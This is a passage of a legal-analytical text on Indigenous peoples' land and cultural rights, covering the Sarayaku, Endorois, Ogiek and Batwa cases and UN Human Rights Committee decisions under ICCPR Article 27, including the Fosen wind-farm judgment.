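The Sarayaku are a Kichwa people of about 1,200 in Ecuador's Amazon forest, two or three days by river from the nearest city. They make important decisions in a community assembly. Unlike Awas Tingni, they had a state title, which Ecuador issued in 1992 for about 135,000 hectares of their territory. In July 1996 the state oil company nevertheless signed a contract that let a consortium including the oil company CGC look for oil in a 200,000-hectare block, about 65 per cent of which was Sarayaku land.

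The oil company CGC entered the territory of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in Ecuador, in late 2002 and laid explosives for seismic surveys, in which crews set off blasts and use the echoes to look for oil. In *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court held that Ecuador had violated the people's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. The judges visited the territory before ruling, their first such visit in a contested case. The government accepted responsibility during the visit.

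Ecuador had earlier argued that CGC had sought an "understanding" with the communities and had carried out "socialisation". The Court held that the duty to consult belongs to the state, which cannot pass it to a private company, least of all the one that wants the oil. The state also has to prove that it consulted properly, which helps communities because it is difficult to prove that a meeting never took place.

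Comparing the standards with the facts shows how far Ecuador fell short.

| What the state must do | What happened in Sarayaku |
|---|---|
| Consult before it decides | It signed the contract without consulting the people, and did not consult them at any later stage |
| Deal with the people's own institutions | CGC approached individual members and went around the assembly |
| Act in good faith, without coercion | The army provided security for CGC's work |
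| Obtain an independent impact assessment | CGC's subcontractor prepared it without the Sarayaku, and left out the social, spiritual and cultural effects |
| Explain the risks | Nobody proved that the people had received the assessment's findings |

The Court did not consider benefit-sharing, because neither side had raised it.

Ecuador signed the oil contract before it joined Convention 169, which took effect there in May 1999. The Court held that the convention applied to later decisions under the contract, such as the approval of the updated environmental plan in July 2002. A government that granted a concession before joining the convention therefore still has to consult before each new stage.

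The Inter-American Court also declared that the duty to consult is a general principle of international law, not only a treaty obligation. This matters because few states have joined Convention 169. The court cited laws and rulings from across the Americas, including countries outside the convention such as the United States and Canada. Because this evidence came mostly from one region, a government in Asia or Africa could reasonably dispute that it shows a worldwide rule.

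According to Brunner and Quintana (2012), in *The Duty to Consult in the Inter-American System*, this was also the first time the Court recognised a violation of a people's collective rights. In its Saramaka judgment, the Court had referred to the rights of the people's members. Collective rights fit consent better because no single member can give it.

The Court was more cautious about consent than it had been in Saramaka in 2007. It accepted that the Sarayaku could reasonably expect an oil project of this size to have a severe impact on their territory and way of life, which sounds like the kind of project that requires consent under Saramaka. But it left consent out when it listed the Saramaka safeguards, and it ordered Ecuador only to consult the Sarayaku about future projects. At one point, the Court's official summary refers to a right to consent where the judgment refers to consultation.

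The judges did not need to decide the question, because Ecuador had not consulted at all. Still, a government could cite the case as evidence that the consent rule is weaker than it looks. Ecuador's 2008 constitution makes consultation about oil and minerals mandatory. If the community withholds its consent, officials must follow "the Constitution and the law", which does not guarantee that a refusal will stop a project.

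### Signatures, payments and a refusal that held

The methods CGC used to get agreement in Sarayaku show why the definition of consent needs so much detail. According to the Court, the company brought a medical team to the communities. People had to sign a list to receive treatment, and the company later used the list as a letter supposedly asking for the oil work to continue. It paid individuals to win over their neighbours, offered gifts, and set up groups to support the project.

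A government that only counted signatures could have concluded that many people supported the oil project. The rules on free and collective consent exclude those signatures because people who needed a doctor had not chosen freely and the list did not come from the assembly.

In May 2000 CGC offered $60,000 for development works, or $50 a person, and 500 jobs for the men of the community. Public offers like this are acceptable, because a company that wants consent has to offer something and some communities will prefer jobs to untouched forest. The following month the general assembly rejected the offer in front of the company's representative. The rejection was probably the clearest statement of the people's will in the dispute, and under the Expert Mechanism's approach it should have ended the project unless Ecuador could prove an exceptional need.

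Instead, in 2001 CGC hired a firm of sociologists and anthropologists to run its community relations. Members of Sarayaku said that the firm tried to divide the communities, manipulated leaders and ran campaigns to discredit them. A rival "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" also formed to reach an agreement with the company.

Several neighbouring communities signed agreements with CGC. They may have had good reasons, and manipulation may not explain every agreement. But oil work on one community's land can pollute a river that others use, so one people cannot consent on behalf of its neighbours. Relations along the river became bitter, and in December 2003 members of another Indigenous community allegedly attacked about 120 Sarayaku on their way to a peace march, while police were present. The Court concluded that the company's efforts to divide people and the state's failure to consult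 had encouraged these conflicts.

Such problems also occur outside Ecuador. The Expert Mechanism reports numerous cases of harassment, arrest and even killing of people who resisted consultations they regarded as traps.

Taking part can also carry a risk where consultation is peaceful. In a case brought by the Sami herder Jovsset Ánte Iversen Sara, Norway's Supreme Court counted the Sami Parliament's participation in favour of the state's decision, although the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism fears that such rulings will discourage people from taking part. But if a community stays away, officials can claim that it had no objections. A court can reduce the problem by treating participation as evidence that the state followed the right procedure, but never that the people agreed.

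Some of the pressure to respect a refusal comes from outside the courts. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for businesses, advises its members not to proceed without consent. A company may also decide that a project is too risky if local people oppose it.

The Sarayaku's refusal held, but they had little legal help enforcing it at the time. In November 2002 a judge ordered a halt to anything that threatened the communities' rights, but the Court later found no evidence that anyone had carried out the order. The Sarayaku declared an emergency and set up six camps of 60 to 100 people each along the edges of their territory. Schools and ordinary work stopped for four to six months, and the food ran out.

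CGC suspended the survey in February 2003, citing circumstances beyond its control, and in November 2010 the state oil company and CGC agreed to end the contract. The crews had left about 1,433 kilograms of explosives on and under the land, and the state had removed no more than 17 kilograms by the time of the Court's judgment in 2012.

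## Evictions for nature reserves: the Endorois and the Ogiek

A government can also take land to stop people from farming, grazing or hunting on it. A nature reserve protects forests, rivers and wildlife that matter to people far away and to future generations, so there is a stronger case that it serves the general good than there is for an oil well or a cattle ranch. It can also attract tourists. Kenya used both benefits to justify removing the Endorois from Lake Bogoria, and mainly conservation to justify ordering the Ogiek out of the Mau Forest.

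### The reserve at Lake Bogoria

The Endorois are a people of about 60,000 who grazed their cattle around Lake Bogoria, in Kenya's Rift Valley, for centuries. The area has green pasture and salt licks that keep the animals healthy. The Endorois also hold their ceremonies there and believe the spirits of all their dead live on in the lake. After independence in 1963, county councils held the land in trust for the Endorois.

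The government declared a game reserve there in 1973 and gazetted it again in 1978. According to the complaint to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009), wildlife officials told some elders that 400 families would receive plots of fertile land. They also promised the community 25 per cent of the tourist revenue and 85 per cent of the jobs. The complainants said the government kept none of these promises. In 1986 it paid 170 of the families 3,150 shillings (about £30) each, or roughly £5,100 for the whole community.

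In 2002 Kenya's High Court dismissed the community's claim. It held that creating the reserve had ended any legal claim to the land and that the 1986 payments had met any duty the authorities owed. The community's representatives took the case to the African Commission the following year.

Kenya told the African Commission that it managed its reserves to give the nation and the local area "optimum returns in terms of cultural, aesthetic and scientific gains", as well as economic gains. It also said that communities in a democracy should contribute to society at large and not "care selfishly" for themselves at the risk of others. This is the greater-welfare version of the productive-use argument, applied to wildlife conservation rather than farming.

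Some of these benefits were real, and the Endorois did not dispute that income from the reserve had paid for schools, health facilities, wells and roads in the area. But a reserve that earned enough to build schools could also have paid its former residents more than £30 a family, or given them the share of revenue that officials had promised.

### Why access was not enough

Kenya also argued that the Endorois kept their access to the land when it became a national reserve and lost only the right to deal with it as owners, for which the government had compensated them. By the time of the case the Endorois no longer paid an entrance fee, but the reserve authority still decided when they could graze cattle, gather herbs or hold ceremonies by the lake.

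The African Commission held that Indigenous peoples are entitled to own their land, not merely to have access to it. With access alone, they would remain exposed to further dispossession, because whoever grants access can withdraw it. Owners can deal with the state and with companies as "active stakeholders rather than as passive beneficiaries". As owners, the Endorois could have refused permission for the hotel that now stands on their land at Lake Bogoria, or charged its operators rent.

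The Commission also adopted the four rules on lost land that the Inter-American Court had set out in the Sawhoyamaxa case. It placed the Endorois under the fourth, which covers land that has lawfully passed to innocent third parties and allows a state to provide other land instead. This rule fits the facts badly, because the Commission later found that Kenya had taken the land unlawfully and that no other community had settled on it. The mistake did not harm the Endorois, since the Commission recommended that Kenya return their ancestral land.

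### A stricter test for Indigenous land

The Commission built a demanding test out of the African Charter's short clause on property:

1. The taking must be lawful and must also serve a public need or the general interest. A useful reserve is still a violation if the state created it unlawfully, and a lawful one is a violation if it serves no public need.
2. The public interest must meet "a much higher threshold" for Indigenous land than for individual private property. The Commission quoted a UN special rapporteur, who thought that only the state's most urgent and compelling interests could justify limits on Indigenous resources, and that few limits, if any, were appropriate.
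3. The limit must pass a proportionality review, and the state must choose the least restrictive measure possible.
4. The limit may not erode the right until it becomes "illusory".

The Commission found the upheaval disproportionate to any public need the reserve served. Even if the reserve was a legitimate aim, Kenya could have achieved it by milder means, because the Endorois had been willing to work with the government. Kenya's own evidence supports this. The government told the Commission that some communities living around national reserves could graze their cattle inside, as long as they did no harm.

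Kenya also failed the legality condition. The wildlife act banned hunting in game reserves but did not require anyone to move out, and the notice creating the reserve did not end the trust that protected the land. The Commission added that forced evictions by definition cannot be in accordance with the law. It found that Kenya had met none of the Saramaka safeguards, and it treated the reserve as a project large enough to need the community's free, prior and informed consent. The community's representatives could not read, so they could not have understood the documents officials showed them.

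The Commission condemned this eviction but left open whether conservation could ever justify a limit on Indigenous land rights. A government could probably still close one stretch of shore to cattle during a breeding season if it had evidence of harm and had sought the owners' agreement. Under the last step of the test, which is closer to an absolute rule, the state may not leave a community with no legal rights in its land, however many animals a reserve saves.

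It is debatable whether taking land from Indigenous owners should have to pass a stricter test than taking it from anyone else. Kenya said that special treatment for the Endorois might look discriminatory, and the Commission replied that treating people differently is not necessarily discrimination when their situations differ. That reply is convincing when the Endorois are compared with a cattle company, but less convincing when they are compared with a poor non-Indigenous family that has farmed the same valley for generations. The Inter-American Court avoids this difficulty by refusing to rank communal and private property.

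The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, pay adequate compensation and give the Endorois unrestricted access to the lake for ceremonies and grazing. It also recommended that they receive royalties from the existing businesses and benefit from jobs in the reserve. Royalties and reserve jobs make sense only if the reserve continues, so the Commission evidently expected Endorois ownership and wildlife protection to coexist.

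### The Ogiek and the missing evidence

The Ogiek traditionally live by hunting and by gathering honey and fruit in the Mau Forest, which covers about 400,000 hectares. In October 2009 the Kenya Forestry Service gave them and other settlers thirty days to leave, saying the forest was a protected water catchment and government land. About 15,000 Ogiek lived there at the time. The African Commission took their case to the African Court, whose judgments are binding.

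In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2017), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights accepted that a state may restrict property rights in the public interest if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Kenya said that it had evicted the Ogiek to preserve the natural ecosystem, but it offered no evidence that their presence was the main cause of damage to it. Reports that Kenya had written or helped to write attributed the damage to other groups that had moved in, the government's own decisions to release forest land for settlement, and "ill-advised logging concessions". Kenya also conceded that the degradation could not be attributed entirely to the Ogiek. The Court concluded that evicting them could be neither necessary nor proportionate.

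When it considered the Ogiek's right to their culture, the Court said that protecting the forest "may in principle" justify restrictions. But a state that relies on this aim must prove it, and Kenya had not said which Ogiek practices harmed the forest or how. A government with better evidence might therefore be able to justify some restrictions. For example, if a survey showed that a valley lost its young trees wherever herds grazed, Kenya could ask the Court to accept a limit on the herds. It would need much more evidence to justify removing the people as well.

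Lucy Claridge and Daniel Kobei, who both worked on the Ogiek side of the case, write in *Protected areas, Indigenous rights and land restitution* that the Court confirmed that the Ogiek could not be held responsible for depleting the forest. That goes slightly beyond the judgment, which was based on Kenya's failure to prove that they were the main cause.

Kenya's argument about the future was stronger. It said that the Ogiek no longer lived as hunters and gatherers, and that their permanent buildings, livestock and farms would seriously damage the forest if they returned. The Court answered that a culture can change and remain distinct, and that Kenya's own restrictions had caused some of the changes. This is a good reply to the claim that the Ogiek had ceased to exist as a separate people, and it is more generous than the romantic passages in the Awas Tingni case, but it does not address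 whether livestock and farms would harm the forest.

The same question came up again when the two sides argued about compensation. The Commission's lawyers claimed almost $98 million for lost livestock and $18 million for farm buildings. Kenya, which had earlier said that the Ogiek had become farmers, now objected that these claims contradicted the argument that they were hunter-gatherers. Both sides had changed their account to suit the stage of the case. If the livestock claim was even roughly right, Kenya's concern about grazing deserved closer examination than its lawyers had made possible.

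Kenya had also defended its control of the forest on grounds of public health and order, partly because of the way the Ogiek buried their dead. The Court answered that Kenya could have used milder means than eviction, such as explaining the burial rules to the Ogiek, helping them maintain their sacred places and dropping the fees it charged them for visiting these places.

The African Court found no violation of the Ogiek's right to life, unlike in the cases of the Paraguayan communities. It held that the right to life in the African Charter protects physical life, not the conditions of a decent existence, and that nobody had proved that the evictions caused the deaths the Commission alleged.

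### Title, tea estates and $1.3 million

In its 2017 judgment, the Court recognised that the Ogiek had the right to occupy, use and enjoy their ancestral lands, but avoided calling them owners. It read the UN Declaration as putting more weight on possession and use than on ownership in the classical sense, which includes the right to sell. Kenya relied on this at the reparations stage, arguing that opening the forest to the Ogiek would be enough without a title, and that giving Indigenous communities title to forests would set "a dangerous precedent across the world".

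In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v Kenya (reparations)* (2022), the Court rejected this argument and quoted the Endorois decision on the weakness of access without ownership. It ordered Kenya to mark out the Ogiek's ancestral land with them and grant them a collective title within two years. Their ownership need not resemble an ordinary freehold, but it must include the right to control who enters. When the Court made this order, five years after its first judgment, the violations remained unaddressed.

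The land the Ogiek claimed includes a tea estate, a flower farm and a logging company's property. The Court told Kenya to open talks between the Ogiek and these businesses, which might lead to a lease or a share of the profits. It was less clear about what happens if the talks fail. In its reasoning, the Court said Kenya must either compensate the businesses and return the land or agree on compensation for the Ogiek. But its formal orders include only the option of returning the land and compensating the businesses. The government will presumably prefer to rely on the reasoning, and the Ogiek on the orders. The orders are the stronger basis because they are what the Court told Kenya to do.

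Both versions go further than the Inter-American Court did in its Paraguay cases, where it left such disputes to the national authorities. Both also strengthen the Ogiek's bargaining position, since a tea company that refuses to pay rent risks losing its estate.

The Court's formal orders are weaker on consent. The Commission had asked the Court to secure the Ogiek's right to be consulted "and/or" their right to give or withhold consent to development, conservation and investment projects. The Court ordered Kenya to ensure that the Ogiek are "effectively consulted" and did not mention consent. A government planning a new reserve could therefore cite the Court to support a lower standard than the one the Commission had applied at Lake Bogoria. The Court also refused to order a public apology or a monument.

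The Commission had claimed about $297 million, based on a survey of the community's losses. Its lawyers admitted that the harm was very difficult to value precisely, and Kenya said there was no proof that anyone had conducted the survey's interviews. The Court set the survey aside and awarded what it considered fair: 57.85 million shillings for material losses and 100 million for moral harm, such as the loss of religious and cultural life. According to Down To Earth's *African court orders Kenya to pay $1.3 million as reparations* (2022), the two sums were worth about $490,000 and $850,000. Together they were less than 0.5 per cent of the claim.

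The money goes into a development fund for the whole community, which the Court put at about 40,000 people. The award for moral harm is about $21 a person. The Sawhoyamaxa received $1 million for moral harm, or about $2,450 for each of 407 people. The Court cited that award as a comparison but gave no calculation to explain the gap. The uncertain survey makes a cautious figure understandable, and title to the land is worth far more to the Ogiek than the fund. But a government that expects to pay so little for decades of evictions has little financial reason to avoid them.

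### The Batwa and fortress conservation

"Fortress conservation" means protecting nature by keeping people out. Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, is an example. The Batwa, who lived there by hunting and gathering, had remained in the forest after the Belgian colonial government made it a reserve in 1937. In 1970 the Congolese government turned the reserve into a national park, partly to protect gorillas, and banned people from living there. Five years later it extended the park from 60,000 to 600,000 hectares. The Batwa's representatives put the number of evicted families at about 6,000 and said that none had received compensation.

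Congolese courts declined to hear the Batwa's claim because they thought it raised a constitutional question. In *Communication 588/15*, the African Commission found that the government had violated the Batwa's rights to property, life, health, religion and culture, among others. It applied the strict test from the Endorois case and held that nobody had proved the Batwa's presence did harm. The Commission adopted the decision in 2022, but it became public only in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *International Human Rights Commission Condemns 'Fortress Conservation'*.

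The Commission said that conservation models that exclude Indigenous peoples from their land without their free and prior consent are "no longer relevant". But in the same paragraph it accepted that such conservation may be necessary in some cases, and said that the state must then carefully analyse the effects on Indigenous peoples and remedy them.

The Commission asked for more than it had in the Endorois case. It asked the government to give the Batwa title to their land, let them return to the park, and repeal every law that keeps them out. It also asked the government to apologise, pay royalties and give the Batwa priority for jobs as park guards. Hiring them as guards is a sensible way to use their knowledge of the forest to protect it.

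The Commission also asked the government to remove all non-Batwa from the Batwa's ancestral land within six months, a request that is much harder to defend. According to the complaint, the non-Batwa include communities that stayed when the park authorities tried to evict them too, and that now farm parts of the forest. The Commission did not say where they should go or whether they should receive anything. In the Endorois case it had held that forced evictions cannot be in accordance with the law. The Inter-American Court was more careful in the Lhaka Honhat case, where it required Argentina to help the settlers relocate.

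The Commission also refused to ask for a law specifically guaranteeing the Batwa's right to consultation and consent, reasoning that a law for one group would be discriminatory. It had rejected much the same argument when Kenya made it against the Endorois. It did recommend a general law on Indigenous peoples' rights, which may give the Batwa the same protection.

### Do residents protect the land better than a park does?

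In the Endorois case, the African Commission said that the Endorois, as the land's "ancestral guardians", were the people best equipped to look after its ecosystems. ABC News, in *African Human Rights Commission condemns Indigenous groups' eviction to protect nature*, later called the Batwa decision the first of its kind to recognise the central role of native peoples in protecting biodiversity, although the Commission had already made a similar claim about the Endorois.

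The African Commission cited no animal counts or pasture measurements to support that claim. Its narrower finding, that Endorois ceremonies do not harm the reserve, is easy to accept. But it also recommended unrestricted grazing, and the herds of a people of 60,000 could affect the lakeshore far more than the ceremonies would.

The evidence in the Ogiek case is better. The African Court noted that the Ogiek still keep clan boundaries in the forest and that each clan looks after its own part. This gives each clan a reason to care for its area, because it has to live with any damage it does. The official reports on who had damaged the Mau are more persuasive, since the government had a strong reason to blame the Ogiek but its own reports blamed loggers and settlers. These reports show that evicting the Ogiek would not have dealt with the main threats, but they don't show how the forest would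 do if the Ogiek returned with cattle.

The Batwa finding rests on a weaker basis. The African Commission accepted that the Batwa had traditionally never hunted gorillas or felled trees and that the forest had fared well under them, and it declared that the park's model of conservation had failed. But the government never sent any arguments, despite repeated reminders, so nobody tested the evidence. A photograph in Inside Climate News shows a ranger in a part of the park that logging had devastated by 2019. This suggests that excluding the Batwa did not protect the forest, although the photograph does not show who cut the trees or whether the Batwa could have stopped them.

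Conservationists can reply that a good record is a poor guide to the future. A small group that left a forest intact for centuries with simple tools may clear it once it has chainsaws, a road to market and more children to feed. Owners are also free to make bad choices. Awas Tingni signed a timber contract, and the Saramaka wanted to go on selling wood. Kenya also argued that it had to protect the forest for future generations, who cannot object if today's owners cut it down.

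A fair test would compare the loss of trees or animals on land with a secure communal title with the loss in parks that have similar soil, slopes and distance from roads. Remote forest tends to survive whoever owns it, so a simple comparison of Indigenous land with other land would credit Indigenous ownership with some of the effect of remoteness. The tribunals relied heavily on historical testimony, which cannot replace such a comparison.

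Even if the conservationists are right about the risk, that alone does not justify the state keeping the land. The African Court ordered Kenya to grant the Ogiek title under its community land and forest laws, as long as these do not weaken the protection of international law. Kenya can still limit felling or grazing on Ogiek land, as it can on other people's land, if it shows that the limit is necessary and proportionate. The main difficulty is that a rare species may disappear before the government has finished collecting proof. A temporary limit on hunting or grazing while scientists study the area, agreed with the owners, would deal with most such emergencies and harm the community far less than an eviction.

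## Minority culture against economic development: Article 27 of the ICCPR

The Endorois, the Ogiek and the Batwa all had to show that they had rights in the land they had lost. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the clause on minority culture, does not require this, because it applies whoever owns the land where members of a minority practise their culture. A Sámi family that herds reindeer through a state forest can therefore complain about a mine there, even if the state clearly owns the forest.

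In *Kitok v Sweden* (1988), the UN Human Rights Committee held that states may normally regulate the economy as they see fit, but Article 27 applies when an economic activity is an essential part of an ethnic community's culture. A dairy farmer who loses a field to a motorway loses property and income, most of which money can replace, but a Sámi herder who loses the last winter pasture may also lose the work through which the family passes on its language.

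The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994) interprets Article 27 as requiring states to protect a minority's culture, including traditional hunting and fishing, against both private companies and the state's own officials. States may also have to involve the minority in decisions that affect it. The article does not give the minority title to the land, so the minority cannot use it to sell the land or charge a mining company rent.

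The Committee has applied Article 27 to very different activities and harms.

| Case | Activity | Project or harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubicon Lake Band v Canada (1990) | Hunting, trapping and fishing | Oil and gas development | Violation |
| Länsman v Finland (1994) | Reindeer herding | Stone quarry | No violation |
| Länsman v Finland (1996) | Reindeer herding | Logging on winter pasture | No violation |
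| Mahuika v New Zealand (2000) | Sea fishing | Law ending claims to commercial fishing rights | No violation |
| Poma Poma v Peru (2009) | Llama and alpaca herding | Wells that dried out the pasture | Violation |
| Billy v Australia (2022) | Fishing, gardening and ceremonies | Rising seas and late defences | Violation |

### Limited impact and denial

The Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree community in northern Alberta, complained in 1984 that the province had opened the band's hunting grounds to oil and gas companies. Treaty commissioners had missed the band in 1899, so it had never received a reserve. Its chief, Bernard Ominayak, based his case mainly on the right to self-determination, but the Human Rights Committee held that individuals cannot use the complaints procedure to claim a right that belongs to peoples. Under Article 27, it found that historical inequities and more recent developments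 threatened the band's way of life. It considered Canada's offer of land and money an appropriate remedy, although the band had rejected the offer. The two sides did not settle the land claim until 2018.

The UN Human Rights Committee did not explain in that case how much harm is too much. It had to do so in *Lansman v. Finland* (1993), in which Ilmari Länsman and 47 other Sámi herders challenged a contract that let a company quarry stone on ten hectares of a Finnish mountainside. The Committee accepted that a state may want to encourage development, but held that Article 27 limits how far the state can go.

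The Committee then set the test that has governed these cases since. A measure violates Article 27 if its impact amounts to a denial of the right, but not necessarily if it has only "a certain limited impact" on the minority's way of life. The Committee found no violation because the quarry was small and the authorities had consulted the herders. It warned that large-scale mining in the same area might violate Article 27, according to ESCR-Net's *Länsman et al v Finland*. It also held that herders who use modern technology keep their protection, which makes Article 27 less likely to confine communities to traditional practices than some of the Inter-American Court's reasoning.

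A project's size is a poor guide to its impact. Suppose a herd spends the winter in ten valleys. A quarry that keeps the animals out of one valley for a month would have a limited impact, but the same quarry in the only pass between the summer and winter pastures could end herding in the whole district.

In the 1996 case, Jouni Länsman and other herders told the UN Human Rights Committee that the forestry board planned to take 55,000 cubic metres of wood from 1,100 hectares of their winter land by 2005. The Committee accepted that logging had caused them extra work and expense. It found no violation because the logging did not appear to threaten the survival of reindeer herding. A third complaint failed in 2005, partly because the Committee thought herding made little money for reasons other than logging.

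### Small harms that add up

If the Committee judged each project alone, a state could destroy a reindeer pasture through a series of projects without ever violating Article 27. A quarry might take one slope, a road might cut across a migration route, and logging might remove some of the lichen that reindeer eat in winter. In 1996 the Committee acknowledged that activities that do not violate the article individually may violate it together. In 2005 it held that it had to consider past, present and planned logging.

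The herders still lost both cases, which suggests that the rule is hard to use. They need evidence of what the pasture was like decades ago, before the first road or sawmill, and the company or the state is more likely than they are to have the records.

The rule also puts the whole burden on whichever project comes last. If a herd can spare three valleys out of ten, the developer who wants the fourth is refused, although that plan is no worse than the first three. This is unfair to the developer, but judging each project alone would let the herd disappear one valley at a time. States could avoid most of the unfairness by working out at the start how much land the herd can lose. The Saramaka judgment's rule on assessing combined effects requires something similar.

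### Taking part and still making a living

The Committee also considers whether members of the minority took part in the decision and whether they will continue to benefit from their traditional economy. Both points counted in New Zealand's favour in *Mahuika*. In 1992 the government gave Māori NZ$150 million towards buying half of Sealord, the country's largest fishing company. In return, a new law ended all Māori claims to commercial fishing rights, including those of people who had opposed the deal. Apirana Mahuika and 18 other Māori complained to the Committee.

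The Committee accepted that fishing is essential to Māori culture, but it found that the government had won broad Māori support through consultation and that the settlement gave Māori a large share of the catch. It reasoned that the opponents' loss served the interests of the minority as a whole. It had reasoned similarly in *Kitok*, where Sweden had limited the number of Sámi who could herd so that herding would remain viable for the rest.

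This does involve weighing the interests of some members of a minority against those of others, but never against the majority's wish for cheaper fish. Such weighing becomes dangerous if the state can choose who speaks for the minority, because a government could then make a deal with a few friendly leaders and present everyone else's objections as an internal disagreement.

Peru failed on both points in *Poma Poma*. Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara herder, raised llamas and alpacas on highland wetlands. The state drilled wells there to send water to the coast, including the city of Tacna. The wetlands dried out, thousands of animals died, and Poma Poma had to leave the land. The authorities had not consulted the community or commissioned an independent study of the effects.

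The Committee asked whether the wells had "a substantive negative impact" on Poma Poma's enjoyment of her community's culture, and found that they did. It recognised that states may promote economic development, but not in a way that undermines Article 27. It required the community's free, prior and informed consent for measures that substantially compromise an activity like herding.

This resembles the case of a reservoir for a large city, which is the best argument against giving communities a veto. The Committee said that such measures must also be proportionate, so as not to endanger the community's survival, but it did not compare the number of people in Tacna with the number of herders. Proportionality was therefore an extra condition for Peru to meet and could not excuse the harm. The Committee did not consider what Peru could have done if the city had had no other source of water.

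### When a state fails to protect a culture

*Billy v Australia* concerned harm from the sea rather than from a mine or dam. Eight people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that the sea was flooding their homes and eroding their land, and that Australia had done too little about it. Seagrass beds and the species that depend on them had disappeared, according to ESCR-Net's *Daniel Billy et al. vs. Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*.

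The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to their homes and family life, but not their right to life, as UCLouvain's *Daniel Billy and Others v Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)* explains. Australia had failed to take adequate measures in time to help the islands adapt. That was a sensible basis for the decision, because Australia alone cannot stop the sea from rising, but it can build sea walls. Article 27 can therefore require a state to spend money to keep a minority's way of life possible.

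In May 2025 the Committee applied the article to people who had already lost their land. The complaint came from 269 Maya whom the Guatemalan army had driven out during the civil war, and their descendants. Former soldiers had received the land as a reward. According to IPRI's *Xanharu* (2026), a digest of decisions on Indigenous rights, Guatemala promised the families land and houses in 2011 but never built the houses.

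The Committee held that forced displacement remains a violation as long as people stay displaced. It found a violation of the right to choose where to live, read together with Article 27, because the families had been unable to maintain ties to their territory for more than 45 years and had given up their traditional dress and languages to avoid persecution. The violations also covered children born after the displacement. Committee member Hélène Tigroudja called Indigenous peoples' rights "by definition, intergenerational" (UN Geneva, 2025).

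The Committee asked Guatemala to pay compensation, build the houses and return the remains of disappeared relatives. It did not ask Guatemala to give back the original land, because the families had complained mainly about the broken promises. A community that wants its land returned has a clearer route through the property clauses of the regional treaties.

### Wind turbines on winter pasture

Committee findings do not bind states as court judgments do, but Norway has made the Covenant part of its own law and given it priority over other legislation. A Norwegian court can therefore cancel a licence that violates Article 27. The 2021 Fosen judgment (*HR-2021-1975-S*) was the first time Sámi parties won a case about a development project in the Supreme Court of Norway by relying on human rights, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme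 Court judgment*.

Two groups of South Sámi herders, each with three family units, share the Fosen peninsula in central Norway and may keep up to 2,100 reindeer between them. In 2010 the authorities licensed wind farms on their winter pastures at Storheia and Roan. The two wind farms, with 80 and 71 turbines, became the largest in Norway.

The two sites cover about 62 square kilometres, or 1.5 per cent of the grazing district. But in late winter the reindeer depend on lichen, which they can reach most easily on high ridges where the wind clears the snow, and these ridges are also good places for turbines.

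In 2020 the appeal court found that reindeer would avoid the turbines and that the pastures were in practice lost. The herds might have to shrink a lot, by up to half according to the herders. One herder, Leif Arne Jåma, made a profit of just under 300,000 kroner in 2018, so a much smaller herd would hardly be worth keeping. If one family gave up, the other two in its group would struggle to gather and slaughter their animals. The court still upheld the licences because it awarded each group about 44.6 million kroner, mostly to feed reindeer in enclosures in winter.

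All eleven Supreme Court judges disagreed. Their reasoning had four main steps:

1. A project violates Article 27 if it has a substantive negative impact on the minority's ability to enjoy its culture. The harm can be less severe than in *Poma Poma*, and judges must consider it together with other past and planned projects.
2. The wind farms had such an impact because they threatened the existence of herding on Fosen. Herding sustains the South Sámi culture and language, which are particularly vulnerable.
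3. The authorities had kept in close contact with the herders and changed some of their plans. That counted in the state's favour, but consultation cannot save a project that does this much harm.
4. Winter feeding was too uncertain a remedy. Nobody in Norway had tried keeping half a herd in a small enclosure for about 90 days each winter, and it was unclear whether this was compatible with Sámi culture.

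### Why the court did not weigh energy against herding

The company, Fosen Vind, wanted the court to weigh the herders' loss against the benefits of renewable energy. The judges agreed that the move to renewable energy was crucial, but they refused to weigh it against the herders' loss. The Covenant's articles on movement, religion and expression have clauses that let a state limit those rights under certain conditions. Article 27 has no such clause, and a state may suspend it only in a public emergency. The judges also reasoned that protection for a minority would be ineffective if the majority could limit it to meet its own legitimate needs.

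The judges left an exception for cases where Article 27 conflicts with another basic right, possibly including the right to a healthy environment. Courts must then balance the two. There was no such conflict on Fosen, because Norway could have produced clean power with less harm to the herders. The energy authorities had considered several other wind power projects in the region in 2009 and had chosen partly by how far planning had advanced.

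The exception could undermine the rule. The court first described a conflict with other rights in the Covenant, which does not include a right to a healthy environment, and then extended the exception to "other basic rights". A government could describe many public benefits as rights, such as water from a dam or hospitals funded by a mine. It could then argue that the rights of millions of people conflicted with those of a few families.

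The best safeguard is to require the government to show that it cannot protect the other right without harming the minority. The court's treatment of the alternatives on Fosen supports this requirement, though the court did not state it explicitly. The requirement is much like the necessity step of the proportionality test, so the judgment is closer to that test than the court's refusal to weigh interests suggests. But here the government must show that another basic right is at stake before any balancing begins.

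### How the herders and the state settled

The turbines kept running after the court found the licences invalid. The company had built them while the dispute was still in court, and because the case formally concerned compensation, the judges did not order their removal. The government began looking for ways to keep both the turbines and the herding. In early 2023, more than 500 days after the ruling, protesters blocked ministries in Oslo, and the government apologised to the herders.

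The southern group reached a mediated settlement in December 2023, and the northern group did so in March 2024. The southern herders accepted the turbines for the rest of their 25-year operating period in return for about seven million kroner a year, extra winter pasture and a veto over any extension of that period.

The settlement gave the herders more than the courts could easily have given them, and they agreed to it. But the turbines were already on the ridges when they negotiated, and a government that had not removed them in two years was unlikely to do so if the talks failed. The court had refused to weigh energy against herding, yet the cost of dismantling the wind farms almost certainly influenced the outcome. A temporary ban on building would have protected the herders better by keeping the pasture intact until the court ruled.

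Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira visited Jåma on the fifth anniversary of the judgment for *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen* (2026). Jåma compared the decades of uncertainty to walking with a nail in his foot. His niece Ingke, who is due to take over from him, was born in 2000, the year wind measurements began on Fosen.

### Øyfjellet and Melkøya

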